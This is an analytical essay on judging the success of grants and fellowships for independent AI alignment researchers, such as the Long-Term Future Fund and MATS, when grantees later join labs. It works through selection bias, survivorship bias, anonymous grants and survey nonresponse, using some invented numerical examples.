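# Attributing credit to independent alignment research when researchers later join labs

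## Independent alignment research and the route into labs

AI alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines the aim more fully as AI that carries out human intentions without causing harm and that people can still oversee and control once it is in use. Much of the work happens inside labs, the companies that build frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nonprofit safety organisations and universities do much of the rest.

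Since about 2017, charitable funders have also paid individuals to do alignment research without an employer. Labs and safety organisations later hired many of these people, and some have done well there. Whether those careers count as a success for the grants depends on what the same people would have done without the funding, which is much harder to find out than where they work now.

### What "independent" means

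An independent researcher is someone who does alignment research on a personal grant or stipend, with no employer directing the work. The independent model means funding such people directly instead of funding organisations to employ them.

John Wentworth (2021) described his own work as an independent researcher in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, published mostly on the web forum LessWrong and spent about a day on each grant application. He used "independent" to mean self-employed and, usually, working without a template, so that the researcher has to work out which problems matter and how to attack them. He thought this suited alignment unusually well because the field had no agreed framework and needed people who were not committed to the strategies of its senior figures.

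"Independent" is also used more loosely to mean outside the frontier labs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses it this way in announcing $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI runs. The programme's first 60 grants went to recipients such as Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero and professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. If those projects succeed, that will be good evidence for research outside labs, but no evidence about people who work without an employer.

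### From self-study to a job

The usual route starts with unpaid study and writing. Wentworth was posting on LessWrong and working on research problems before he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried several things over the next year and got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start what they were aiming for would need only a few months.

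The next step is a grant, and when Wentworth wrote, the best place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He relayed a rough model from one of its managers, in which successful applicants usually had one of three things: an application that showed a real understanding of the problem and a strategy for it, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on the writing, so a typical grantee had produced some research before receiving any money.

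In *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2020), one LTFF manager said that organisations often pass over people who might or might not turn out to be excellent, because firing hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. The manager said a grant for independent work can "derisk" such people by giving them a portfolio to show. On this view, a later job at a lab is part of what the funder was paying for.

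Many people also pass through a training programme, a fixed-term fellowship with mentors and a stipend. The best known is MATS, which reported when advertising its summer 2026 programme that it had taken in 446 fellows over four years. According to MATS, its autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks, with mentors from labs and safety organisations, and offered $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Such a fellowship is somewhere between a grant and a job, because fellows have no employer in the ordinary sense but work closely with a senior researcher.

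Such fellowships now seem to be the default way in for researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would still graduate in 2026. The 23 interviews that MATS held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 show why labs and safety organisations like these programmes. Senior people who can supervise juniors are scarce, so organisations hire those who need little supervision. The evidence they trust most is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a colleague who has, and a few months under a lab mentor provides that evidence.

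The steps do not always come in this order. LTFF gave MATS $316,000, and in 2023 many MATS participants were applying to LTFF for money to continue work they had begun at MATS (Linch and calebp, 2023, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*). In a 2024 survey of alumni of the first four MATS programmes, summarised by Richards, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment and 29% were researching it independently. Only 46% of alumni, 72 people, answered. In a later cohort, MATS found 33% doing independent research about five months after the programme. These people did independent research after their training, sometimes as a bridge to a job and sometimes, presumably, because they had not found one.

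### The Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Its departing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it had been one of the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals. In 2020 it funded 34 of 211 applications (16%), for a total of about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 (30%), for about $9.1 million. The people who decided on grants were mostly part-timers who spent three to ten hours a week on the fund alongside other work, often in alignment.

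Over its life, LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million (Lundin 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*), or about $42,000 a grant. That total is small next to all philanthropic spending on AI safety, which 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts at under $5 billion by mid-2026. Not all of LTFF's money went to independent alignment researchers. Its remit was the long-term future in general, and its better-known grants include a forecasting site, a podcast and a research group at Cambridge. The number of grants therefore overstates how often LTFF tried the independent model.

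Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, announced its closure on 11 August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (calebp, 2026), he explained that other funders had moved into the area since 2017 and that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do. He also mentioned legal friction from, among other things, grants to individuals. The outgoing managers were to give about $2.8 million of the remaining balance to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million was to go to a successor.

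Parikh explained the change of name by writing that LTFF's track record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and that a new team using the name would inherit a reputation it had not earned. He offered no data, but his remark complicates using LTFF's results as an argument for the independent model. If the results reflect the original grantmakers' eye for talent, another team making the same kind of grant might do far worse. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can similarly explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that its assessment of LTFF cannot be relied on for the successor, which it plans to evaluate afresh in early 2027.

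The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin and a seed grant of roughly $1 million. Individuals can still apply, and grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. But the emphasis has shifted towards backing founders. Lundin argues that the field has plenty of ways to develop people but too few organisations to employ them.

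Lundin expects most grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. A fund with such results will have a few famous grantees whether it does better or worse than the alternatives, so a donor cannot use them to judge which is true.

### Three things people call a track record

The phrase "track record" covers at least three different things. It can mean the work someone did while independent: the papers, posts and code that the grant paid for. It can mean everything the person did later, including a celebrated result at a lab five years on. Or it can mean the difference the grant made, which is however much of all this would be missing had the funder said no. (Bergal uses the phrase for something else again, the list of grants.)

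A grant or training programme can make little difference even to a very successful career. In their 2023 appeal for donations, Linch and calebp listed grants they were proud of, but warned that any given one would quite probably have been funded elsewhere in some form. Alumni of training programmes vary in how much credit they give them. In answers that MATS collected in 2024, one respondent said that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, would not exist without the programme. A founder of Timaeus, another safety organisation, said the effect was "very hard to say", but that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway and MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Both are beneficiaries' own guesses, but the Timaeus founder at least framed the estimate correctly, by crediting MATS with the head start rather than with all of the organisation's work.

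Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let Y stand for a person's total research output, counted over the whole career and not just the grant period. Three versions of that total matter:

- Y(I) is the output if a funder supports the person as an independent first.
- Y(E) is the output if a lab or safety organisation employs the person from the start.
- Y(0) is the output if the person gets neither a grant nor an alignment job at that time.

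Work done while independent is one part of Y(I), and later work is another. Neither is a difference. To ask whether the grant helped is to ask about

Y(I) − Y(0),

and to ask whether independence is better than a job is to ask about

Y(I) − Y(E).

It is easy to confuse the two. Suppose two researchers have each produced 10 units of output after starting on a grant. The other numbers in this example are invented, and they would have to be invented for real people too.

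| | Y(I) | Y(E) | Y(0) | Did the grant help? | Was it better than a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 10 | 6 | 2 | +8 | +4 |
| Researcher B | 10 | 13 | 9 | +1 | −3 |

The grant helped both researchers, and it was the best option for A. B would have done nearly as well with no help and better in a job. But anyone who looks up their publications sees 10 for both, because we can observe only Y(I) for someone who took the grant. We observe only Y(E) for someone who goes straight to a lab, and only Y(0) for someone who gets neither.

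Y(0), the outcome without funding, is rarely zero. Lundin expects that applicants who cannot get money in time may do a PhD or take a safer job, and either can lead back to alignment later. Applicants who go without funding may also leave the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is by a researcher who had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. LTFF and another fund then turned him down, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

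His case also shows that a comparison with Y(E) assumes the job exists. For someone no one will hire, the relevant comparison is with Y(0). A funder cannot always create a job by giving the money to an employer, since the managers MATS interviewed were short of supervisors even where they had funds. LTFF's own managers disagreed about whether independent work was better than a job, which is the sign of Y(I) − Y(E). The one who spoke of derisking thought it hard to do great work alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Others worried more about bad incentives inside established institutions, especially academia. Their grantees' careers could not settle the disagreement. Systematic follow-ups, such as an evaluation of LTFF's 2018 and 2019 grants and an audit of 17 training programmes, cover only parts of the field.

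Four things distort the credit given to independent research as researchers move from self-study to a lab. First, fund managers choose applicants who have already written something good, so grantees would probably have outperformed rejected applicants even without funding. Second, during and after the grant, people whose projects came to nothing take other work and are left off lists of former grantees. Both effects make the independent model look better than it is. Third, when a lab hires a researcher, papers that grew out of the grant period may appear under the lab's name, which makes the model look worse than it was. Fourth, from the day the grant starts, nobody can observe what the researcher would have done in a lab job over the same period, and this could bias the estimate in either direction.

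## Grants go to people who were already likely to succeed

Suppose a funder looks up everyone who applied five years ago and finds that the people it supported are now far ahead of the people it turned down. The grants may have caused some of that gap, but the part that would exist without any funding is selection bias.

### Splitting the gap

The funder can observe the average Y(I) of the people it funded and the average Y(0) of the people it rejected. (This assumes that rejected applicants got neither another grant nor an alignment job at the time. Some do, which muddies the comparison.) Nobody can observe the average Y(0) of the funded group, which is what they would have produced without the money. Subtracting that unknown quantity and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but splits it in two:

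average Y(I) of funded − average Y(0) of rejected

= [average Y(I) of funded − average Y(0) of funded]

+ [average Y(0) of funded − average Y(0) of rejected]

The first bracket is the effect of the grant on the people who got it. The second is selection bias, which is positive whenever the funder picks people who would have done better than the others even without a grant.

In a simplified, invented example, 100 applicants each either succeed or fail. Thirty are strong and 70 are average. Without a grant, 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the average ones succeed. A grant raises anyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The funder has 20 grants and is good at identifying strong applicants, so it picks 16 strong applicants and 4 average ones.

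Without grants, 10 of those 20 people would have succeeded (16 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1), or 50%. With grants, 60% do. The 80 rejected applicants include 14 strong people and 66 average ones, so 15 of them succeed (14 × 0.6 + 66 × 0.1), or 18.75%. The gap is 41.25 percentage points, of which the grants account for 10 and selection for 31.25. A donor who attributed the whole gap to the grants would overestimate their effect about fourfold.

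If the grants had no effect, 50% of grantees would still have succeeded, compared with 18.75% of everyone else. Even if each grant had cut its recipient's chance of success by 10 percentage points, grantees would have succeeded more than twice as often.

The example also assumes that a grant helps everyone equally, which is generous to funders who pick the strongest applicants. Suppose instead that a grant does nothing for strong applicants and adds 30 points to an average applicant's chance of success. The funder that is good at spotting strong applicants would see 56% of its grantees succeed, but its 20 grants would add only 1.2 successes. A funder that gave all 20 grants to average applicants would see 40% succeed and would add 6 successes. Nobody knows whether alignment grants work like this, and a funder that judges itself by how well its grantees do can't find out.

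### What fund managers look for

Published write-ups from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) strongly suggest that its managers chose people on evidence that also predicts success without a grant. In the fund's *May 2021* report (2021), fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research, but he backed $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on it. Shimi had a PhD in distributed computing and had written a literature review on alignment that Gleave admired. Evan Hubinger, then at the safety organisation MIRI, was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi was also looking for a permanent position, which he had found hard to get during the pandemic. His PhD, writing and mentor would all have helped him even if LTFF had rejected his application.

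In the same round, four of the six managers gave the highest possible score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth, whom the report praised for a large body of influential work. Later that year, LTFF paid an anonymous researcher $90,000 for six months of independent work. *Long-Term Future Fund*, the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the second half of 2021, gives a strong track record in alignment as the only reason for that grant.

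Some grants went to people whose research was largely finished. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn work they had already posted on LessWrong into academic papers. We can credit the grant with the papers, but hardly with the ideas in them.

Each renewal is another round of selection. LTFF had supported one researcher, Logan Smith, for two years at $40,000 every six months, and its managers could have stopped at each renewal, as they did with other grantees. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), by LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, gives anonymised examples of applications that LTFF or another large funder turned down. Zhang thought the most common reason on his list might be that LTFF had funded the applicant before and found the results mediocre. So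 anyone LTFF has funded for several years has been selected several times, and the later decisions used results from the grant period itself.

Not every grant fits this pattern. Oliver Habryka recommended $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to work as Wentworth's apprentice, while admitting that he had little information about Eziz. LTFF also gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for compute for his first technical safety project. Grants like these probably involve less selection on past research, so the recipients' later careers would be better evidence of what grants do. They are a minority of the grants that LTFF chose to describe at length, though LTFF may write more about people when there is more to say about them.

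LTFF's bar for funding also changed. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Over the next eleven months the rate fell to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that money had become scarcer and that the bar peaked around September 2023. If grantees from late 2023 do better than those from 2022, the higher bar could explain the difference even if the grants were no more useful.

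Gleave wrote that LTFF could rarely change someone's career path by funding a PhD, and that such grants had "most often merely accelerated their entry into a PhD program". Most PhD students can find other funding, but independent researchers have fewer alternatives, so a grant may matter more to them.

### Training programmes select even harder

MATS took 120 fellows for its summer 2026 programme, according to its *summer 2026* page. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an analysis hosted outside the programme's main website, counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%), which fits the official number of fellows. Most applicants were eliminated in two steps. Language models scored the applications against set criteria, which left 804 people, and mentors then reviewed those and ranked 189.

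MATS advertises on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure covers only people who were admitted, and there is no comparison group. A programme that takes about one applicant in eighteen could report a high figure even if it taught its participants nothing. Completed applications also rose from 878 for the seventh programme to 2,210 for the tenth, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. If the pool grows faster than the number of places, the success rate can rise even if the training doesn't improve.

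In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, so these were very motivated people, and some of them would surely have got into alignment another way. But we can't tell from this figure how many. Someone who would attend MATS unpaid may still need what it provides. 72% of respondents called mentorship either the most valuable part or a significant part of the value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

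The same answer would be more worrying from an independent researcher, because a personal grant consists of little except money. If someone would have done the same research for the same hours unpaid, the grant added almost nothing to it. (Few people can afford to, of course, and doing it at weekends is not the same.)

### How well can anyone spot talent?

The funder in the example was good at recognising strong applicants. If real funders are worse at this, selection bias is smaller and the grants deserve more of the credit for whatever gap remains. The table changes only whom the funder picks, with the same 100 applicants, 20 grants and 10-point effect.

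| Whom the funder picks | Grantees who succeed | Rejected applicants who succeed | Gap (points) | Selection bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strong, 4 average | 60% | 18.75% | 41.25 | 31.25 |
| 10 strong, 10 average | 45% | 22.5% | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 strong, 14 average (as in an average lottery) | 35% | 25% | 10 | 0 |

There is some evidence that selectors are not very good. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) describes an informal exercise in which an anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher noted how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

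The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the researcher had been neither too harsh nor too kind overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main weakness is that the researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory. Knowing how people turned out probably pulled those remembered impressions towards the outcome, in which case the real first impressions were even less accurate. But some of the change reflects growth that no rater could have seen at the time. The researcher also judged people from a meeting, whereas an LTFF manager could read an applicant's work and call their references. The exercise is therefore decent evidence about first impressions but weaker evidence about grant decisions.

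Chan adds several stories of early failure, including his own. OpenAI turned him down for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and he later worked at two safety organisations. He collected these stories to encourage people who had been rejected, so we can't use them to estimate how often selectors make mistakes.

MATS has more systematic data, since its mentors rate the fellows they supervise. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well information from when fellows applied, such as education, test results and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores, predicted those ratings. This information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of between 55 and 67 fellows. The overview, by MATS (2026), also reports that applicants who scored well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but among fellows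 the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings.

These figures cover only people who were admitted. Someone who got in despite a poor coding score must have impressed the reviewers in another way, and that strength may be why the mentor rated them highly. The test could therefore be of some use for choosing among the 2,203 applicants even if it is useless for ranking fellows.

The same overview concludes that application scores work well for screening out the weakest applicants. Its evidence is that mentors almost never ranked people who scored near the bottom, but this shows only that the mentors agreed with the scores. Someone would have to follow up with those people to find out whether they would have done badly.

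Most plausibly, selectors can tell clearly strong applicants from clearly weak ones but do little better than chance near the cutoff. If so, comparing grantees with everyone the funder rejected introduces a large selection bias. The bias is small if grantees are instead compared with applicants who narrowly missed a grant, which is what regression discontinuity relies on.

If even senior researchers can't tell early on who will be exceptional, LTFF may have picked a few exceptional grantees more by luck than by judgement. That would weaken Parikh's view that LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, though LTFF's managers may well have been unusually good judges.

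### People with good offers may never apply

So far the comparison has been between grantees and rejected applicants. A donor choosing between funding independent researchers and paying organisations to hire people will want to compare grantees with direct hires instead. The bias in that comparison is the difference between how well grantees would have done in a job and how well the direct hires did, and it can be in the opposite direction.

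Suppose that 50% of grantees would have succeeded in a job, and that 60% succeed as independents. Independence is better for them by 10 points. But if labs and safety organisations got the first pick of researchers, 70% of their direct hires might succeed. Independents would then appear to do 10 points worse than employees, although every one of them chose the better route. The selection bias is −20 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

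Grantmakers know a version of this as adverse selection, and Gleave gave it as a big reason for his reluctance to fund PhDs. Good candidates can usually get money from universities or governments, so the applications LTFF saw would be "disproportionately those whom other funders have chosen to reject". He made an exception for Amon Elders, who got $250,000, because Elders was ineligible for most of the usual funding and ended up with five PhD offers. His lack of other money wasn't a bad sign, since most of the usual funders couldn't have supported him.

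Linch warns new donors that LTFF may already have rejected a project they come across. Several donors told one of his colleagues that they had funded something because they were confident LTFF would fund it, and in several of those cases LTFF had said no. Linch also describes an applicant he had doubts about. Another grantmaker funded the applicant without the same checks, and none of his worries came true. So a rejection by another funder is some evidence against an applicant, but far from proof.

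His post is about projects that other funders passed over and doesn't discuss people with job offers. Extending his argument to them is an inference, though a natural one. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, made it about his own programme when he wrote that the best people would presumably take something better, such as an immediate job, if they could get it. He pointed out that MATS pays less than a job at a leading safety organisation and carries less prestige. People would presumably choose such a job even more often over a personal grant, which comes with no mentor or office.

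However, some people prefer independence to a job, as Wentworth did. If the most original researchers are also the ones who least want a boss, the bias could disappear or reverse. To settle this, we would need to know what job offers grantees had when they applied, which LTFF only occasionally includes in its public reports.

The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different comparisons. Grantees can be both stronger than the people LTFF rejected and weaker than the people labs hired. Comparing them with the rejected applicants would then make the independent model look better than it is, and comparing them with the lab hires would make it look worse.

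### Screening as a service

A defender of grants and training programmes can accept most of this and reply that picking good people is useful in itself, because employers can more easily judge a candidate who has already passed a selection process. On this view, part of what looks like selection bias is a service to employers, who would otherwise have to pay to find these people themselves.

MATS alumni seem to value being vouched for too, nearly as much as learning something. When MATS surveyed them in 2025 about how the programme had helped, the most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 people, but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the counts are weak evidence about the average fellow.

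When a grant helps a researcher get hired, the value of that help depends on what the lab would have done without it. If the lab would have overlooked the researcher, the grant changed that person's career, and that change counts as an effect of the grant, not as selection bias. If the lab would have found the same person after a longer search, the benefit is the time saved, which won't show up in the researcher's output. If the lab would have hired someone else just as good, the grant mostly affected who got the job.

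The reply is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that selectors are poor judges. Screening is valuable to employers only if it is accurate, and the more accurate it is, the more of the grantees' success comes from selection. If it is inaccurate, the grants may deserve more of the credit, but employers learn little from who received one. The coding test at MATS shows how a test can affect who gets in without being much use to future employers in predicting performance.

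Screening would also favour training programmes over personal grants, because programme mentors can give employers the first-hand references they trust most. A funder who has paid for a year of solitary research can usually offer only the original application and the researcher's publications, which employers can already read.

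## Who is missing from the record

Some of a funder's past grantees are hard to find, although the comparisons so far assumed that it could look up all of them. The ones who are easy to find mostly did well, so judging the whole group by them is survivorship bias.

### How grantees drop out of view

Researchers most easily go missing from the record by publishing nothing, though a grantee who published nothing may still have done some work. Some researchers finish work and never post it, or post it where a search won't find it. Others leave the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment* announced one such departure, but most people who leave presumably just take another job and stop posting. They also have little reason to answer a survey about their career in alignment.

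An outsider can easily mistake one of these cases for another. *Review of past grants*, a critique of grants made by EA Funds, focuses on $100,000 that LTFF gave a company in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer found no trace of the game, and an LTFF manager agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. The reviewer also complained that some independent researchers' proposals had not led to any published papers. This complaint is weaker, because much alignment research never becomes a paper. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 68% of respondents had published alignment research since joining the programme, most commonly as LessWrong posts.

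LTFF knows more than it has made public. In the comments on the critique, a fund manager explained that grantees submit progress reports every six months. In another comment, a manager listed better public retrospectives among the first things they would do with more time. The progress reports would help distinguish people who did nothing from people who did something obscure. But they presumably stop soon after the funding ends, so they can't show what became of anyone five years later.

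Other grantees are missing because they opted out of public reports, which EA Funds made optional in 2021. Asya Bergal, then LTFF's chair, defended the change in the discussion of *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021). Several people had told the fund they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Bergal sympathised with applicants who feared for their job prospects, or who needed money for mental health support and didn't want that widely known. She thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. She may well have been right, but an evaluator would want to know where the people who worried about future employers later worked.

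### An attempt to find everyone

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what had happened to the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. The fund's first two rounds had gone mostly to established organisations, but by late 2018 a new team was making more grants, and more speculative ones, and publishing its reasons.

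He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and drew his own conclusions, mostly without contacting anyone. He wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the effort, and to see how much an outsider could learn this way. He left out 5 grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23, worth $803,650, into five categories.

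| Sempere's verdict | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 6 |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 5 |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 3 |
| Failed | $110,000 | 3 |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 6 |

Not all of these grants were for research. Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, and neither covers a research grant. One covers $39,000 for Robert Miles to make YouTube videos about alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. The other covers $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected. The table therefore describes LTFF's early grants in general and only partly describes the independent model. Sempere did write that individuals doing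 research had mostly done well. Those who hadn't seemed to him to have had vaguer plans, but he added that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed.

He showed the remaining assessments to some of LTFF's managers but did not publish them. He argued that most grantees had taken a risky bet in good faith and that a bad public review could hurt them, especially if he had got it wrong. This was considerate, but it means the published evaluation names two successes and none of the at least six grants he found disappointing.

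### How much the unknown grants could matter

Sempere was at first inclined to count grants with no visible output as failures. When he followed up on some of them, he found that a few of the grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Counting all six unknown grants as failures therefore probably understates the success rate, but leaving them out overstates it if people who produced nothing are harder to find.

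It is possible to avoid guessing by working out the worst and best cases. Call a grant a success if it did as well as expected or better, which gives 11 successes out of 23. The true success rate must then lie between

successes ÷ all grants = 11 ÷ 23 = 48%,

which assumes that all six unknown grants failed, and

(successes + unknowns) ÷ all grants = 17 ÷ 23 = 74%,

which assumes that they all succeeded. Dropping the unknowns gives 11 ÷ 17, or 65%. That figure is correct only if the unknown grants succeeded about as often as the others.

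Including the five grants that Sempere did not evaluate widens the range further. Counting dollars instead of grants also widens it, because the unknown grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for those he could judge.

| Assumption | Share of grants that succeeded | Share of money that went to successes |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 unknowns failed | 48% | 41% |
| The 6 unknowns are left out | 65% | 63% |
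| The 6 unknowns succeeded | 74% | 76% |
| The 6 unknowns and 5 unevaluated grants failed | 39% | 33% |
| The 6 unknowns and 5 unevaluated grants succeeded | 79% | 81% |

Sempere summed up the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate", without showing how he got there. If meeting expectations counts as success, his table gives at least 48% for the grants he evaluated. Across all 28 grants, the share of successful grants falls to 39% only under the harshest assumption. The share by money is closer to his range, but he didn't say he was weighting by money. His summary makes these grants look worse than his data justify.

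The success rate for the 23 grants is probably nearer 48% than 74%. A researcher who had done something well known would have turned up in a search, so the six grants with unknown outcomes probably failed at a higher rate than those Sempere could judge. He left out the five unevaluated grants because of his own connections, so their omission is no sign that they failed.

These percentages show how much missing information can affect a simple count, but they don't measure the grants' effects. For 23 grants, the range was still 26 percentage points wide after a short search, and LTFF later made hundreds more grants.

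### Grants without names

Since the rule change in 2021, outsiders can't repeat Sempere's exercise in full. Between January 2022 and April 2023, LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked for no public report, according to Bergal and colleagues. Over the following eleven months, Zhang and colleagues report, 25 grantees with $790,251 asked LTFF to anonymise their reports and another 13, with $529,819, asked to have no public report at all. (The anonymous entries in the published list add up to about $1 million, so at least one of the figures for that group is off.)

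An anonymous entry still shows how much LTFF paid and what for. One was $63,242 for six months to move into alignment research, and another was $48,000 for six months of training and independent interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. Readers can count these as grants for independent work but can't find out how they ended. If a grant has no report, readers can't count it either.

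Linchuan Zhang, the lead author, wrote that he had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. LTFF had meant them to protect people with sensitive personal reasons or research that could be dangerous to publicise. He suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity just because disclosing their funding source can be a nuisance. At least one other manager disagreed with him.

If his suspicion is right, the missing names are not mainly those of people who failed. Someone who expects to be hired by a lab may prefer not to have a grant from an effective altruism fund on record, and so may someone who expects to fail. It is hard to say which group is larger, so an evaluator knows neither the direction nor the size of the bias. This makes anonymous grants harder to account for than abandoned projects, where only the size is unknown.

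### Alumni who don't answer

Surveys also miss people. Only 46% of alumni answered MATS's 2024 survey, and 78% of those who did were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (0.46 × 78%), if no nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. The range is wide because more than half of the alumni are missing, compared with about a quarter of Sempere's 23 grants.

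People who have left alignment seem less likely to reply, so the true figure is probably below 78%. But some very successful alumni are also too busy to fill in forms, and the figure would be as low as 36% only if everyone who didn't answer had left.

A correction that MATS made to its survey results shows how much a few responses can change the smaller percentages. In its analysis, one respondent, or 1.4%, was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful instead of safer. Critics of the programme care about this figure most. Two more alumni who did such work first completed the survey in September 2024, too late to be included. Adding them would nearly triple the figure, to 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS fairly objected that this would be misleading, because several other alumni had also answered late and would have to be added too.

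MATS acknowledged that its employment data were incomplete and planned to look up separately where each of its alumni had ended up, since this is usually public. Looking people up is better than asking them because it includes those who don't reply, but Sempere found that this method has gaps too.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and 123 responded. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, so the response rate was roughly 28%. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

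The analysis treats blank answers as "no", so an alumnus who had received funding but skipped the question counts as unfunded. A reported rate can be too low for the people who answered and too high for alumni as a whole. Breaking the results down by cohort makes them less reliable because it can leave very few respondents in each group. In one cohort, all four respondents had published something since the programme.

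### The bias can go either way

So far, leaving people out of the record has mostly made grants look better than they are, but a different choice of whom to count can make them look worse.

Suppose a funder supported 20 independent researchers some years ago. Labs hired four of them, six are still independent, and ten have left the field. The output figures are invented and cover everything each person has produced since the grant.

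| What happened to them | People | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by a lab | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Still independent | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Left the field | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone | 20 | 3.1 | 62 |

If the funder puts its best-known alumni on its website, a reader will see an average of 10, more than three times the true figure. If a sceptic instead tracks down everyone who is an independent researcher today, the average is 2, about a third too low. Someone who finds all ten people still working in alignment gets 5.2. Nobody has counted anything wrongly. (None of these averages is the effect of the grants, either, since the four people whom labs hired may have been the strongest applicants to begin with.)

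Independent researchers as a group may seem unproductive partly because labs keep hiring the productive ones. Suppose that two of six independent researchers have produced four pieces of work each and the other four have produced one each. If a lab hires the first two, the average among independent researchers falls from two to one. The hiring doesn't make their grants any less useful, and an alignment funder might even count both jobs as successes.

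Research on AI academics supports this picture of hiring. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used a large public database of publications and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. According to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026), that study found that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations.

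That ratio compares people who differ in both age and citations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of being highly cited. Its direction is more trustworthy than its size, because it comes from a statistical model and can be very large when the veterans hardly ever move.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides better evidence that published work itself gets people hired. It covers about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the economists could compare accepted and rejected authors with similar ratings and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students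 and postdocs, who are probably the academics most like independent researchers on short grants.

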